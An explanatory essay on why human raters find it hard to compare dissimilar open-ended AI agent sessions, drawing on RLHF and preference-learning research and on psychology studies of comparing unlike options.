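# Why human raters struggle to compare two open-ended interactions

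## What are raters asked to compare, and why call it apples and oranges?

Developers of AI systems often rely on human judgement to decide which behaviour to encourage. They commonly collect it through pairwise comparison, in which a person, called a rater, sees two samples of a system's behaviour and says which is better. Developers use the answers to test systems and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pairwise comparison suits short answers to the same request, but it works less well for long interactions that each have their own task, surroundings and conversation.

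The difficulty came up in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built for experiments with AI agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act in them. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) paired people with agents there for five-minute sessions. The person (the "setter") asked questions and gave instructions, and the agent (the "solver") carried them out. In the team's live tests, setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per session.

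A rater might have to decide which of two such sessions went better. The events in this example are made up, but people really gave these instructions to DeepMind's agents. In the first session, the setter asks for a tower of four different objects in the living room. The agent gathers the objects, knocks the stack over once and has three of them stacked when time runs out. In the second, the setter asks what colour the living-room rack is, then whether the wardrobe is the same colour, and then for the cushion to the right of the bed in the bedroom. The agent answers the first question correctly and the second incorrectly, then wanders into another room before bringing the correct cushion.

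The first agent nearly finished one hard job, while the second finished two of three easier ones. A rater has to weigh a missing fourth object against a wrong word about a wardrobe. The house also varies between sessions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced the multi-room Playhouse, where each copy of the house has its own arrangement of rooms, furniture and objects, so an errand that is short in one session can be long in another.

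### Why people compare instead of scoring

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of it. In a video game, a program can compute the reward from the score. Nobody has a formula for the reward in most of the things people ask of one another. The Interactive Agents Team use the example of asking someone to set a cup down near you. A formula for that would have to cover the many ways of wording and fulfilling the request, ignore the colour of the cup, and define "near".

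The same team had tried to write such formulas. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes a "lift" task, for which a programmer must decide how high an object has to rise and whether that height depends on the object. Writing a formula for a question like "what are you looking at right now" is even harder, because the right answer has no fixed wording. The formulas were also a poor guide to what people want. When the team trained an agent on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as counting and lifting, the agent did well on those tasks but badly when people judged it on 162 situations taken from real sessions.

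A person could score each piece of behaviour directly instead of using the formula, but keeping the scores consistent is hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a judgement of one item on its own has no grounding, so the rater has to keep the scale steady from memory. With two items on the screen, each serves as the reference point for the other. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that scores in DeepMind's live tests varied between people, and between sessions for the same person. The team attributed the variation to the setters' freedom to choose their own tasks. Setters also gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which made those agents look better than they were.

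Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, directly tested scores against comparisons by having the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways, once with scores from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two paintings at a time. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Kendall's W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a smaller study with eight participants, also found that comparisons were more consistent between people, and that they were faster.

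Zhao and colleagues, however, only paired paintings from the same category, so an expert never compared a landscape with a figure painting. The comparisons therefore gave no common scale across categories, and the researchers had to go back to the 1-to-5 scores to get one. Their result is good evidence for comparing like with like, but it doesn't make the tower and the cushion any easier to compare.

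### From a pair to a trained agent

An agent may need thousands of hours of experience in training, too many for raters to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and trained a second model to predict their judgements of the rest. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The agent acts, and software records the sequence of observations and actions. This record is a trajectory. One complete interaction from start to finish, such as a five-minute Playhouse session, is an episode, and a short piece cut from a trajectory is a segment.
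2. Software picks two segments and shows them to a rater as video clips. The rater's choice becomes the label for that pair.
3. The labelled pairs train a reward model, a neural network that takes in behaviour and puts out a score.
4. The agent trains on those scores as if they came from a formula. Its new behaviour supplies new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

The clips in these experiments lasted one to two seconds, and raters typically answered in three to five seconds, so each label took little time. For a set of simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 700 human comparisons per task, and across their experiments people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers claimed only that they found comparisons easier to give than scores "in some domains".

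Chatbots are trained in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a process with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then train a reward model on human preferences between its answers, and finally train the language model further using the reward model's scores. This process is now one part of a longer one. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers can use that check as the reward. Human preferences matter most for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

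### What the reward model assumes about a choice

To learn scores from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule starts from utility, a number standing for how good an option is by the rater's standard. For a trajectory, researchers generally take the utility to be the sum of the rewards earned along the way, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. If raters never wavered, they would choose option A over option B whenever U(A) was greater than U(B). Real raters do waver, so the rule gives a probability instead:

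P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley's review of the wider field, names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable uses of such methods. Chess uses a closely related formula to estimate one player's chance of beating another from the gap between their Elo ratings.

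Suppose the tower session has a utility of 3 and the cushion session a utility of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the tower session with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. If the utilities were equal, it would predict 50 times in 100.

Training reverses the calculation by estimating the unknown utilities from the raters' known choices. The training program adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the pairs. In the example, a vote for the tower session adds 0.31 to this sum and a vote for the cushion session adds 1.31. A vote for the cushion session therefore moves the scores further, and in the opposite direction.

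Only the difference between the utilities enters the formula, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Utilities of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. The formula has no term for dissimilarity, meaning how much two options differ feature by feature, regardless of their difference in overall value. If the alternative were a second tower session instead of the cushion session, with the same room, the same four objects and a utility of 2, the Bradley-Terry model would still predict 0.73. Yet a rater might see at once that the second tower fell over more often, but have to guess when the alternative is the cushion session. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but they applied the same 10% to every pair.

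### The problem as DeepMind's team stated it

In November 2022 the Interactive Agents Team explained why they had not asked raters to choose between whole sessions. Much earlier work, they wrote, assumes that people choose A over B if they assign A the higher utility. That works well when people can easily tell which utility is higher, as they tend to when they can compare the two intuitively. But the team noted that "very dissimilar experiences may be hard to compare." They described two fully open-ended interactions, each with its own Playhouse setting, dialogue and tasks, as an "apples vs. oranges" scenario.

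The set-up makes sessions differ greatly, since the house changes and setters ask for what they like, within at most a loose prompt. The team reported "from experience in our setup" that these differences make comparison hard, but they did not measure the difficulty. The paper contains no agreement rate for raters comparing whole sessions and no record of how long such comparisons take. The team also did not train a reward model on whole-session comparisons to see how much worse it would be.

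The researchers considered making the sessions more alike by fixing the starting conditions and asking the person to attempt the same interaction twice. They decided against this because the surroundings are hard to control in settings such as robotics, and because a long interaction can diverge even from an identical start. Instead, they had raters mark moments of progress and error within a single session, and treated those marks as comparisons between earlier and later points.

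Text summarisation is the team's example of a task without this problem, because a language model can produce two summaries of the same text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this with Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach. One model's summary says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Another model's summary mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves, but leaves out how recently the two met. The rater can check both summaries against the post and apply a single standard, which is how faithfully each one conveys the post to someone who will read nothing else. Both summaries must also be under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

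The shared post also helps the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' model scores a summary together with its post, and both summaries in a pair are of the same post. If a post is easy to summarise and this raises both scores equally, subtracting one score from the other removes the effect. Nothing guarantees this cancellation for the tower and the cushion. Any credit or blame that a rater gives the task itself can stay in the difference, mixed with the credit or blame for what the agent did.

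Even summaries can be hard to compare. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters carefully and monitored them throughout, and the raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%. People therefore disagree about a quarter of the time even when they share a text, a standard and a length limit. The Playhouse work has no corresponding figure for pairs of whole sessions. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the claim more generally, saying that comparisons require "roughly comparable trajectories" and are hard for people when the starting conditions or the agent's task vary between episodes. They cite DeepMind's paper for one of the remedies but offer no data on the difficulty, so their survey shows that other researchers find the claim plausible without adding evidence for it.

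## How did earlier work make sure that the options were comparable?

Before 2022, researchers who collected preferences about behaviour seldom faced a comparison like the tower and the cushion. In most of their experiments, both options were attempts at the same small task, such as driving a simulated car up a hill or winning at Pong. Many researchers also started both attempts from the same state, cut them to a second or two, or replaced the rater with a program. They did this sometimes to help the rater and sometimes for other reasons, such as saving time or making a test repeatable.

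### Two attempts from one starting state

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli defined each question to the rater as a comparison between two short trajectories that begin in the same state. This requires a simulator that the researchers can set to any state they choose. In one task, balancing a bicycle, the software sets the bicycle at a certain tilt and lets one policy (a rule for choosing actions) control it. The software then restores the same tilt for a second policy, so any difference between the two rides comes from the policies or from chance.

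The trajectories lasted 10 steps in the task of driving a car up a hill, and 300 steps on the bicycle, which came to a few seconds of riding. Wilson and colleagues explained the shortness by the needs of the rater: short pairs are "intuitive and manageable" to assess. They gave no such reason for the common start, but it has a clear use in their model of the rater. The rater has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever trajectory lies closer to what that policy would have done from the same state:

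P(A over B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

Here d(A) is the expected distance, summed over steps, between trajectory A and the trajectories the target policy would produce. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry one, and σ sets how much the rater's judgments vary. When both trajectories start at the same point, the rater measures them against the same standard.

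Wilson and colleagues worried about pairs that were too similar, because people find these hard to judge and make mistakes on them. One of their two methods for choosing questions therefore looked for policies whose trajectories differed a good deal. Random questions often produced pairs that were hard to tell apart. On the hill task, the learner needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 from their other method, which picked the questions likely to change the learner's beliefs most. This is consistent with what DeepMind's team later said about very dissimilar experiences, because two trajectories with the same task, start and length can look quite different and still differ mainly in how well they do one thing. The experiments can't show what people find hard, since the "expert" was a program that knew the target policy.

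Starting both options from the same position doesn't always make them comparable. In the bicycle task, the bicycle is bound to fall from most positions whatever the rider does, so a good policy and a bad one look much the same. The researchers therefore had to start it close to balance.

Some methods hold even more constant by asking which of two actions is better in the same state. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that this is demanding for the rater, who has to foresee where each action will lead. They consider whole trajectories the least demanding to compare, because the rater can see the outcomes. Making two options more alike can therefore make them harder to judge if it hides the consequences.

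### Whole trajectories in small worlds

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked for judgements of whole trajectories. The agent showed its latest attempt, and the expert said whether it was better than the best one so far. The researchers had in mind swarms of robots, where even an expert may be unable to write a reward for each robot, but their experiments were much simpler. In one, a car always started at rest from the same position and had 1,000 time steps to climb a hill. In the other, a policy chose drug doses over 12 months for a simulated cancer patient, who always started with a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity. After about 15 comparisons, the agent caught up with a method that learns from an expert's demonstration. The same researchers' *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) had used one robot in a maze and a pair of interacting robots.

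In the cancer task, too, the expert was a program. It added tumour size to toxicity at the end of the year and preferred the treatment with the lower total. A doctor might have had to weigh a treatment that left a smaller tumour against one that left the patient less poisoned, but the researchers had decided in advance how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour. The tower and the cushion are hard to compare because they require the same kind of decision.

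In 2017, Wirth and colleagues wrote that comparing a new trajectory with the best earlier one requires the two to be directly comparable, for example by sharing an initial state. They called this "a standard assumption for most PbRL algorithms" (PbRL is preference-based reinforcement learning). They were mainly concerned with what the algorithm can learn. If two trajectories start in different situations, a preference may reflect the situation or the policy, and the algorithm cannot separate the two. They knew of no algorithm that could handle such preferences and listed the problem as open. They suggested that one possible solution was to account for how well an agent could expect to do from each start.

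### Short clips from different states

Christiano and colleagues had already done without a common starting state that year. They did not assume that they could reset the system to any state, so their segments "generally begin from different states". They acknowledged that this makes the raters' choices harder to interpret, but said that their algorithm overcame the difficulty. Their results support this for the tasks they used. On the simulated robot tasks, 700 labels per task were enough to train an agent that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as labels computed from the true reward, depending on the task, except on one task where they were more useful.

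Wirth and colleagues discuss this method, but they also said that no algorithm could cope with different starts. The two statements are easier to reconcile given that the comparisons have different purposes. A judgement of two whole trajectories is meant to show which policy is better, and a lucky start can make the worse policy look better. Christiano and colleagues' reward model scores each moment and adds up the scores. It can learn that moving forward is good from clips that start anywhere, provided that raters judge the movement and ignore the starting position.

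The researchers' written instructions asked raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. For the Atari games, the researchers added, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". Raters were to ignore whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

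The instructions also defined what counted as better. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and the height of the centre mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied, so raters never had to weigh height against speed. For a robot arm reaching for a target, staying at a medium distance throughout was better than being near for part of the clip and far for another part. Before judging an Atari game, raters had to play it for five minutes.

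These rules suit a game with one goal. Passing a car is good on any stretch of road, so a rater can compare two stretches without knowing what came before. In the Playhouse, setters invent the tasks as they go, and nobody can write the list of priorities beforehand. A rater also needs to know what came before, because whether picking up a cushion is progress depends on what the setter asked for.

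### How long should a clip be?

Short clips remove much of the variety that makes whole sessions hard to compare, but Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length mainly to save the raters' time. They found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which were 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

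Clips can also be too short. When the researchers replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, they found they would have needed significantly more comparisons for the same result. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

Lack of context may explain why the method failed in Qbert, a game in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. An agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, while agents trained on choices computed from the game score eventually did almost as well as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short Qbert clips "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate." But they trained only one agent per game on human choices and did not test longer clips in Qbert.

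A follow-up the next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It kept the 1.7-second clips but added recordings of an expert playing and used a different learning algorithm. This time, human choices worked about as well in Qbert as computed ones. The reward model trained on human choices missed small differences over short stretches, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it tracked the score well over 1,000 steps. The short clips seem to have lost some detail without making the game impossible to teach.

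### The "can't tell" button and the 10% error rate

In Akrour's and Wilson's work, experts had to choose one of the two options. Christiano and colleagues let raters answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software left pairs marked "can't tell" out of the training data. Later datasets and simulations adopted this "unable to compare" option.

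The "can't tell" button was for clips that a rater did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In the pendulum task, the researchers expected many such answers because the pendulum was often off the screen. But if only one pendulum was visible and it had not fallen, raters were to prefer that clip. The Atari instructions asked raters to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. So the answer mostly marked clips that were hard to make out, although it could also cover pairs of clear clips in which neither was better. The researchers discarded these pairs and did not train the reward model on them, and the paper gives no count of them.

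For the pairs that remained, the researchers made their allowance for 10% of random answers. Half of these go to each side, so the Bradley-Terry probability P becomes:

0.9 × P + 0.05

In the earlier example, the tower session had a probability of 0.73 of beating the cushion session. The adjustment lowers this to 0.71. It matters most for lopsided pairs, because the probability can never go above 0.95, however large the difference in utility. Christiano and colleagues wanted this limit because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

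Ibarz and colleagues kept both the button and the 10% assumption, and reported that their raters made mistakes between 5% and 10% of the time. Random answers are right half the time, so the assumption accounts for an error rate of only 5%. The rest would have to come from close calls, where the Bradley-Terry formula already predicts some errors. Mistakes at this rate did little harm in most games but significantly hurt the agent's performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The researchers gave only an overall range, so we can't tell from their figures whether raters made more mistakes when two clips had less in common.

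### Raters made of software

Human judgements are slow to collect, and nobody knows the true utilities behind them, so researchers often test new methods on simulated raters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make such raters more realistic. Earlier simulations mostly used a perfect rater that always chose the segment with the higher reward. The B-Pref rater starts from the total reward R of each segment and can depart from perfection in several ways:

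1. If both segments earn less than a set threshold, the program skips the pair, as if a person had marked it incomparable.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, it calls the pair a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses segment A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))). This is the Bradley-Terry rule with an extra number β for the rater's consistency. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the better segment wins every time. The program can also give more weight to the end of a segment, to imitate a rater who remembers the last moments best.
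4. It then flips the choice with a fixed probability, which was 10% in the tests of such mistakes.

Every step depends on rewards or a fixed chance, not on how dissimilar the segments are. The skipping rule also gives "incomparable" a narrower meaning than it had for Christiano and colleagues. A B-Pref rater skips a pair only because both segments are poor, not because they are hard to compare.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, changing one feature of the rater at a time. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct and often did badly when some were wrong. On a task with a four-legged walker, a rater who could skip pairs or declare ties was more useful than a perfect one who always had to choose. If people make more mistakes on dissimilar pairs, those mistakes could do considerable damage. But mistakes in the B-Pref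 benchmark don't depend on how dissimilar the options are, so it can't measure that damage, and an algorithm can do well on it without facing options that are hard to compare because they are so different.

### One prompt, several answers

Language models made it easy to restore a common starting point. A prompt contains all the text the model has to go on, so developers can return to the same point by submitting it again, whereas Wilson and colleagues needed a special simulator. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the best of four continuations of one text. The 2020 work on Reddit summaries used the same set-up, with the post as the common starting point.

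But because both answers respond to the same prompt, the labels contain no comparisons between prompts. This is fine if developers only want to know which answer to a given request is better, but they cannot tell from the labels alone whether a good answer to one request is better than a good answer to another.

Chatbot developers who train on human preferences still have raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the standard reward model still uses the Bradley-Terry rule. But developers no longer use short clips, and they have mostly dropped the list of priorities that told Christiano's raters what to look at first. An answer can run to several pages, and raters may have to weigh its accuracy against its tone or length.

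## How do people compare things that have few features in common?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to judge college applicants, job candidates or household goods. Their experiments suggest that people rely on the features the options share. When the options share too few, people look for a broader standard that applies to both. None of these experiments involved AI agents, so we can only infer how the findings apply to the tower and the cushion.

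### The shared feature counts for more

In *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) had people compare pairs of students and predict the difference in their college grades. Both students had a score on one common dimension, such as English skills. Each also had a score that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for student A and need to achieve success for student B. A dimension influenced people's predictions more when both students had a score on it than when only one did.

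In Slovic and MacPhillamy's five experiments, the effect persisted when people were warned not to give the common dimension extra weight, and when they received feedback on the correct answer with rewards for accuracy. It was also substantial when all the dimensions had the same average and spread, so differences in scale don't explain it. Slovic and MacPhillamy proposed that people give the common dimension more weight because comparing two values of one dimension takes less mental effort than weighing one dimension against another.

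Both agents had to move objects, but only the tower session involved stacking and only the cushion session involved questions. A rater would probably give extra weight to how well each agent moved objects. The wrong answer about the wardrobe would count for less, because the tower session has no answer to compare it with. This would be a bias more than random noise. If every rater relies on the same shared feature, they may agree with one another while neglecting much of what the agents did.

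*The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) tested the idea on consumer choices, with about 3,000 respondents at an airport and a science museum. In one problem, people chose between health clubs. For any two clubs, they had one piece of information about both and two other pieces that were each given for only one club. Kivetz and Simonson found that such choices can often lead to intransitive preferences, in which people prefer club A to B, B to C, and C to A.

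The same could happen with three Playhouse sessions. Suppose session 1 has a colour question and a tower, session 2 a colour question and a cushion errand, and session 3 a cushion errand and a tower. Session 1 has a better answer than session 2, session 2 has a better errand than session 3, and session 3 has a better tower than session 1. A rater who compares each pair on the task they share prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. No utilities can fit this pattern, because U(1) would have to be greater than itself. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three sessions the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, although the rater has a clear preference every time.

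Kivetz and Simonson also found that buyers interpreted missing information in favour of the option that was better on the common attribute. For example, buyers tended not to mind that club A's driving time was missing if the club was ahead, but could treat the gap as a reason to reject it if the club was behind. Missing information had less influence on people who thought about the importance of each attribute before choosing, and on people who enjoy effortful thinking. Thinking about priorities beforehand may help more than a warning like Slovic and MacPhillamy's, which had not helped.

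### Which features line up?

The psychologists Dedre Gentner, Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin proposed that people compare two things by matching up their parts, which helps explain these results. An alignable difference is a difference in something both things have, such as the noises that dogs and cats make. A nonalignable difference is a feature of one thing with no counterpart in the other, such as a dog's habit of fetching. In 1993, Markman and Gentner asked people to list differences between pairs of things. Participants listed more alignable than nonalignable differences overall. They listed more alignable differences for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, and more nonalignable differences for dissimilar pairs than for similar ones.

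*Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice* (Lindemann and Markman, 1996) tested whether people neglect a nonalignable difference even when it matters to them. In the study, 56 people read descriptions of four pairs of fictitious colleges and chose one college from each pair. In each pair, two topics appeared in both descriptions (alignable differences), and two more appeared in only one (nonalignable differences). Over the four choices, a person could therefore mention up to eight of each.

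The 32 people who typed a reason for each choice mentioned an average of 2.94 alignable differences and 1.81 nonalignable ones. The 24 who thought aloud while choosing mentioned an average of 5.96 and 3.66. On topics that other participants had rated as more important, those thinking aloud still mentioned more alignable differences (3.17) than nonalignable ones (1.58). One participant compared two colleges on their range of degree programmes and the accessibility of their teachers, which both descriptions covered, and remarked that the two were "just really similar". The participant never mentioned that one college had an excellent reputation or that the other strongly emphasised teaching.

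Lindemann and Markman measured what people talked about, which may differ from what decided their choices. Participants also read about each shared topic twice, once for each college, which may explain part of the gap. Estes and Hasson (2004) questioned the broader theory's claim that alignable differences are more noticeable, and Jameson and colleagues (2005) replied with new data that supported a different interpretation of their results. The finding about choices has more support, since Lindemann and Markman's result matched an earlier one by Markman and Medin, who used video games instead of colleges.

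Applied to the two Playhouse sessions, the distinction gives a rough list of what a rater could match up:

| Feature | Tower session | Cushion session | Does it line up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | Three objects stacked, after one collapse | Correct cushion brought | Partly |
| Going off course | Knocks the stack over | Wanders into another room | Partly |
| Instructions completed | None out of one | Two out of three | Yes |
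| Answering questions | No questions | One right, one wrong | No |
| Building to a plan | Three objects out of four | No building | No |

A rater is most likely to overlook the last two rows, which contain much of what the setters asked for. The most directly comparable row is a crude count, which makes the tower agent appear to have achieved nothing.

Lindemann and Markman also had 60 other people rate how positive the statements about colleges were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some saw each statement beside its counterpart, and others saw it alone. For the 12 topics on which one statement was clearly more positive, the ratings of the two statements differed by 2.22 points when people saw them together and 1.11 when they saw them apart. People seem to find it harder to judge how good a fact is when they see it alone. Similarly, a rater who sees only one tower may not know whether three objects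 out of four is a good result.

### Falling back on a broader standard

In *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives*, Johnson (1984) asked how people choose between products that have almost no concrete features in common. For example, a television has a screen size, while a refrigerator has freezer space. Johnson explained that consumers can form an overall impression of each product and compare the impressions, or look for a more abstract feature that both products have, such as how necessary each one is.

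In two experiments by Johnson, students used more abstract criteria to compare products that were less alike. In the first, 11 students thought aloud about 22 short stories, including one in which Susan must choose between a bicycle and a stereo to buy with her birthday money. Separate judges rated how abstract each criterion was, from 0 (very concrete) to 10 (very abstract). The students' criteria averaged 4.33 for two products of the same type, 5.95 for different but related products, such as a stereo and a television, and 7.11 for unrelated ones, such as a washing machine and a stereo. In the second experiment, 12 students chose for themselves between products described on a screen, and the averages were 2.25, 5.88 and 7.25. For unrelated products, the most common criterion in both experiments was necessity.

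Students also made fewer comparisons as the products became less alike. Over the two experiments, the average fell from 1.3 per choice for products of the same type to 0.8 for unrelated ones. Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that, with unlike products, students looked more between features of the same product and less between the two products. The shift was statistically significant for eight of the 11 students whose recordings survived. Johnson took this as a sign that students were forming overall impressions, but noted that searching for an abstract criterion could produce similar eye movements.

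Both experiments had small samples, but their results agree closely. Neither found that students who said they knew more about the products used less abstract criteria. Lindemann and Markman, however, cite a study in which bicycle experts were more likely than novices to take missing information into account. Johnson pointed out that few people are experts on two unrelated kinds of product. Likewise, raters who have to judge both stacking and conversation may rarely be experts on both.

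Abstract criteria are also less exact. Johnson contrasted a car that gets 25.5 miles per gallon with one that is "economical", and speculated that vaguer criteria leave more room for error. Overall impressions may not be comparable across categories either. Someone can think Budweiser is a good beer and Coke a very good soft drink without thinking Coke is better than Budweiser.

For the two sessions, helpfulness or skill might take the place of necessity, and the verdict could depend on which one a rater chose. The cushion agent probably wins on helpfulness, but the tower agent has a good case on skill because its job was much harder. Raters could disagree even if they watched both sessions carefully and made no mistakes.

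Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, call such a standard a "covering value". In their example, a university is choosing between two candidates for a lectureship. One has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the other has 40 and 7. Judging on research alone or teaching alone would settle the choice. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no general scale of academic quality for trading one against the other, so the selectors have to pick a standard. Many models of choice, including Bradley-Terry, do assume a single scale of utility. Even if such a scale exists, a developer who asks only which session was better leaves each rater to decide what "better" means.

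### Judging together and judging apart

A developer could avoid the comparison by having raters score each session separately. But people can prefer one of two options when they see them together and the other when they see each alone. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70.

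*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered, on average, $33,200 to the one with more experience and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the more experienced one or $32,700 to the one with better grades. The gap between the candidates was clear when students judged them separately and much less certain when they judged them together, but the change between the two conditions was highly significant.

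Hsee argued that this happened because some attributes are harder than others to evaluate in isolation. The students knew what a good grade was, but couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw 10 beside it. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one with less sound distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw both would pay $228 for the clearer player and $204 for the one that held more discs. Those who saw only one would pay $212 for the clearer player and $256 for the other. Hsee then told other students the usual range of distortion, so that they could judge a figure by itself. The reversal disappeared, and these students would pay more for the clearer player whether they saw the two together or separately.

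A rater can't use a session about fetching a cushion as a reference point for judging one about building a tower. Comparing sessions should therefore have less of an advantage over scoring each one separately when the sessions are unlike, though nobody has tested this in the Playhouse.

The closest cases in Hsee and colleagues' review involve options from different categories. In one experiment, people overwhelmingly chose improving Denver's air over adding a video recorder to their television. When they saw each option alone, most would pay more for the recorder. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people judge an isolated option against others of its own kind. In another of Hsee's studies, students thought a friend who gave them a $45 scarf was more generous than one who gave them a $55 coat, because the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat. A rater who scored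 the two sessions separately might likewise judge the tower against other towers and the cushion errand against other errands. The tower agent could then get the higher score for a very good attempt at stacking, even if the same rater would choose the cushion agent in a direct comparison.

People can even value an option less because it contains more. Hsee (1998) asked people to value a dinner set of 24 intact pieces and a larger set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set valued the smaller set more highly, while those who saw both preferred the larger. Raters who score interactions separately might similarly give an agent a lower score for attempting an extra task and failing.

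Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, ran preregistered replications of three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 participants. People who judged options separately again favoured the lesser option in all three, by between 0.32 and 0.99 standard deviations. The preference for the greater option in joint judgement was weaker, at 0.33 standard deviations in one study and 0.09 in another, where the result was compatible with no effect. The evidence that separate judgement distorts preferences therefore looks stronger than the evidence that judging options side by side corrects the distortion.

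There is less support for a related claim by Hsee and Zhang (2004), that seeing two options together makes people overestimate how much the difference between them will affect their happiness. Anvari and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021) and reproduced the original result in only one. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*.

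### What length adds

Most of these experiments used descriptions a few lines long. Lindemann and Markman's participants left out important facts even though each college description had only six sentences. A rater who watches two five-minute Playhouse sessions in a row has to remember one while judging the other. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate judgement as two ends of a continuum, because someone who sees options one after another may recall the earlier one and compare. A rater with two recordings falls between those ends. As the rater forgets more of the first session, fewer features are left to match up, and the judgement probably comes closer to two separate scores.

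What a rater sees early may also affect how they interpret the rest. Kivetz and Simonson cite experiments in which people began to favour one option partway through a decision and then distorted new information to suit it, even if they had started with no preference. A rater who sees a correct answer near the start of one session and a collapsing tower near the start of the other might more readily excuse the first agent if it wanders later.

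Raters may also give extra weight to how a session ends. In a study that Hsee and colleagues review, people judged two salaries over four years. One was higher overall but fell each year, while the other was lower overall but rose. People who saw the salaries separately favoured the rising one, and those who saw both slightly preferred the higher one. They could see the figures, so the preference for the rising salary reflects a liking for improvement rather than a failure of memory. Memory could have a similar effect, and Lee and colleagues allowed for this in their simulated rater. Either tendency could favour the cushion session, which ends with the agent delivering the right object, over the tower session, which ends with one object still missing.

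## Can the difficulty of a comparison be predicted?

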